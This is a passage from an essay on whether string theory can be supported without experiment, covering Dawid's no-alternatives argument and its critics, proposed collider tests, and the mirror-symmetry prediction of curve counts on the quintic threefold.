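The number of people looking for alternatives to a theory also matters. Oriti argues that physicists should deliberately develop many competing theories, because failing to find an alternative means little unless people have really looked for one. He notes that careful scientists seldom claim that their theory has no alternative, and usually mean only that it is the best available.

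#### Where does the 0.3 come from?

The result also depends on the starting probability that there are no rivals. If we start at 0.01 instead of 0.3, a failed search for rivals raises our confidence in the theory only from 0.207 to 0.212. If we start at zero, because we think there are always countless theories nobody has thought of, our confidence doesn't rise at all. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that untested theories can gain support in this way.

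According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Tarun Menon objected in 2019 that the no alternatives argument makes a noticeable difference only if we choose the starting probabilities with implausible care. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities the argument needs are reasonable in a successful research field.

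Much of the case depends on the third argument, which appeals to a field's record of success. Particle physics has such a record. Physicists came to trust the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, well before 2012, when they found the Higgs boson they had predicted nearly fifty years earlier. But in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), the historian Jeroen van Dongen questions another supposed precedent, general relativity. Einstein was checking his theory against the motion of Mercury while he was still developing it, and rival theories were circulating at the time, so general relativity was never in string theory's current position. The Standard Model is not a perfect match either, because experiments had confirmed many of its other predictions before 2012.

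The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory called loop quantum gravity, thinks string theory has alternatives and that the evidence has turned against it. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he argues that failed expectations dramatically lower the theory's probability. One was that the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetric partners. Suppose the probability of finding them was 0.5 if string theory is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. Finding nothing then lowers our confidence in the theory from 0.50 to about 0.35, which is less than it was before anyone searched for rivals.

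String theorists can reply that their theory never fixed how heavy the partners are, so finding none was almost as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The failure to find them would then count only slightly against the theory. But if the theory makes finding the partners hardly more likely, then finding them would have given it hardly any support either.

#### Could a metaphysician argue this way?

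Dawid's argument doesn't help much with composition. A metaphysician can't say that the "always" answer has no known alternatives, since "never" is one. She also can't cite a track record, because nobody has checked which earlier theories of composition were right.

Dawid calls a theory viable, roughly, if its predictions will agree with the data. "Always" and "never" would both agree with any data about the garden. His argument is meant to estimate how a test would turn out if we could carry it out, so it applies to theories that are untestable at present but not to those that are untestable in principle, which have no test result to estimate.

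### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Physicists and philosophers met in Munich a year after Ellis and Silk asked for a conference. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* pointed out that Ellis and Silk's standard would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous forty years. The dispute continued. In 2024 the former physicist Sabine Hossenfelder compared string theory to a zombie that eats people's brains, and Wolchover reports that Woit still calls it a failure. The title of his 2006 book, *Not Even Wrong*, refers to his complaint that the theory isn't definite enough to be wrong. *Particle physics* (2025) contains the same criticism, that string theory "never made any unambiguous prediction".

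Dawid says that string theorists have become more cautious in public. In the 1990s many expected to complete the theory soon, but now they usually say that it is worth pursuing rather than that it is probably correct. This position is much easier to defend and closer to Baron's view of metaphysics. Dawid himself thinks the arguments for the theory are as strong as they were 25 years ago.

Others, including DeMont, Faraggi and colleagues (2025), are looking for ways to test string theory against data. Their *Experimental Particle Physics Priorities 2025* recommends a collider with about four times the energy of the present one, which they think could be ready 10 to 15 years after a decision to build it. They would use it mainly to study the Higgs boson. It could also find particles that string theory allows, such as supersymmetric partners, but theories without strings allow them too, so finding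 them would not favour string theory by much.

*Landscapes at Colliders* (2025) proposes a way to test part of a multiverse. In some models, the differences between universes depend partly on new particles with masses from about a tenth to two hundred times that of a proton. A collider might then produce many copies of nearly the same particle, or cascades that fill the detectors with tens of particles at once. Finding nothing would rule out these models but not other kinds of multiverse.

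### Counting curves

Nobody has checked string theory against nature, but mathematicians have checked some of its mathematics, and the best-known case began with a disagreement.

Geometers have long counted the curves that lie on a given space. In 1849, Arthur Cayley and George Salmon found that a smooth surface whose equation has degree three contains exactly 27 straight lines, if we allow complex numbers as coordinates and include points at infinity. The quintic threefold is a similar space with one more dimension, and its equation has degree five, meaning that every term multiplies five coordinates together. Each complex number consists of two ordinary numbers, so the quintic's three complex dimensions amount to six ordinary dimensions. String theorists need six dimensions to be curled up, and the quintic is one of the simplest shapes they can use.

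A typical quintic contains 2,875 lines, which are curves of degree one. The German mathematician Hermann Schubert found this number in the nineteenth century by two methods. Sheldon Katz showed in the 1980s that a typical quintic contains 609,250 curves of degree two, or conics. Nobody yet knew how many curves of degree three, or cubics, it contains.

#### The physicists' shortcut

By then string theorists suspected that the possible shapes for the extra dimensions come in pairs, called mirrors, which look very different but lead to the same physics. The quintic has 101 adjustable numbers that determine its shape and one that determines its size, while its mirror has one for shape and 101 for size.

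*A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory* (Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues, 1991) used this idea to count curves. The group wanted to calculate how strongly certain particles interact if the extra dimensions form a quintic. Strings can wrap around the curves in the quintic, and each curve adds a correction, so a direct calculation requires knowing how many curves there are. On the mirror, the same interaction needs no such corrections, so the group could calculate it exactly. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) describes this as using the classical geometry of one space to simulate the difficult quantum corrections of the other.

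The result was a series in a quantity q that depends on the size of the quintic:

5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

To read off the curves, the physicists assumed a rule. A curve of degree k adds k³ to the coefficient of qᵏ and again to the coefficients of q²ᵏ, q³ᵏ and so on, because a string can wrap around it more than once. Each line therefore adds 1 to every coefficient after the 5, each conic adds 8 to every second one, and each cubic adds 27 to every third one. This gives:

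1. 2,875 lines, from the first coefficient.
2. (4,876,875 − 2,875) / 8 = 609,250 conics.
3. (8,564,575,000 − 2,875) / 27 = 317,206,375 cubics.

The first two numbers match those mathematicians had already found. The group went on to degree ten, where the number of curves has thirty digits.

They had not proved the rule, but they believed it because every division came out exactly. If the rule were wrong, there would be no reason for the third difference to be a multiple of 27, and the conditions became more demanding at higher degrees. Morrison (1992), in *Mirror Symmetry and Rational Curves on Quintic Threefolds*, explained the calculation to other mathematicians and listed the steps that still lacked a proof. He also pointed out that the claim that every such space has a mirror is false if taken literally, because some spaces have no adjustable numbers for shape, so their mirrors would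 have none for size, which is impossible. He suggested that the claim might hold for most spaces.

#### The mathematicians' number

Meanwhile, two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were using computers to count the cubics by a difficult method of their own. *Forgotten Motives* (Manin, 2014) quotes the physicist Brian Greene, who says the two results were compared at a conference in Berkeley in 1991. The physicists' number was 317,206,375, and Ellingsrud and Strømme's was 2,682,549,425.

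In an interview published by SMRI (2024), a mathematics institute in Sydney, Philip Candelas recalls that the geometers trusted Ellingsrud and Strømme because they understood the method in principle, while the physicists pointed to their own paper. Ellingsrud and Strømme then found an error in their computer code, corrected it and got 317,206,375. The news spread in an email that said "Physics wins". Greene remembers that this took about a month, and Candelas remembers a year. Morrison's guide still has "Not any more!!" after its sentence about difficulties with the third number.

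Katz's *Rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds* later listed several other spaces where the counts agreed. Ellingsrud and Strømme's *Bott's Formula and Enumerative Geometry* (1994) used a new method to count cubics on other spaces, and its results also agreed with the physicists' predictions. According to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024), Alexander Givental proved the original claim about the quintic in 1996.

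Both groups calculated the same number by unrelated methods, so when their results differed, at least one group had made a mistake, and when they agreed, both were very unlikely to be wrong. Dawid's second argument, about unexpected explanations, also fits the episode quite well. Physicists developed string theory to describe particles and gravity, and it helped them solve a problem in pure geometry they had not set out to solve.

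### Is a theory with good mathematics true of the world?

Xenia de la Ossa, one of the physicists who made the prediction, says in the SMRI interview that string theory may not be the final theory, but that nobody can take away the new ideas it has produced. Candelas goes further and doubts that such a rich theory could fail to apply to the physical world in some way. It includes both gravity and quantum mechanics, and the mathematical claims it has led to have all turned out to be correct.

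But a theory can produce good mathematics without being true, as Kelvin's theory of knotted atoms did. A quintic would contain 317,206,375 cubics even if there were no strings, and Givental proved this without assuming that strings exist. In Sober's terms, the result is equally probable whether or not nature contains strings, so it doesn't favour either hypothesis.

Candelas could reply that the count makes string theory more probable indirectly. Physicists were not sure that the theory made mathematical sense, and a wrong count would have given them reason to suspect that it didn't. The gain is real but limited. Suppose we start by thinking that string theory is right with probability 0.2, contains a hidden contradiction with probability 0.3, and is consistent but false of our world with probability 0.5. Even if mathematicians ruled out the contradiction, the probability that the theory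 is right would rise only to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

The number of cubics rules out much less than that, since it concerns only one part of the theory. No number of these consistency checks can raise string theory's probability above 0.29, because a theory that is consistent but false would pass them too. Only evidence about the world, perhaps including the indirect kind that Dawid describes, could raise it further. Theories of composition reached the corresponding limit much sooner, since three particles are enough to show that they are consistent.
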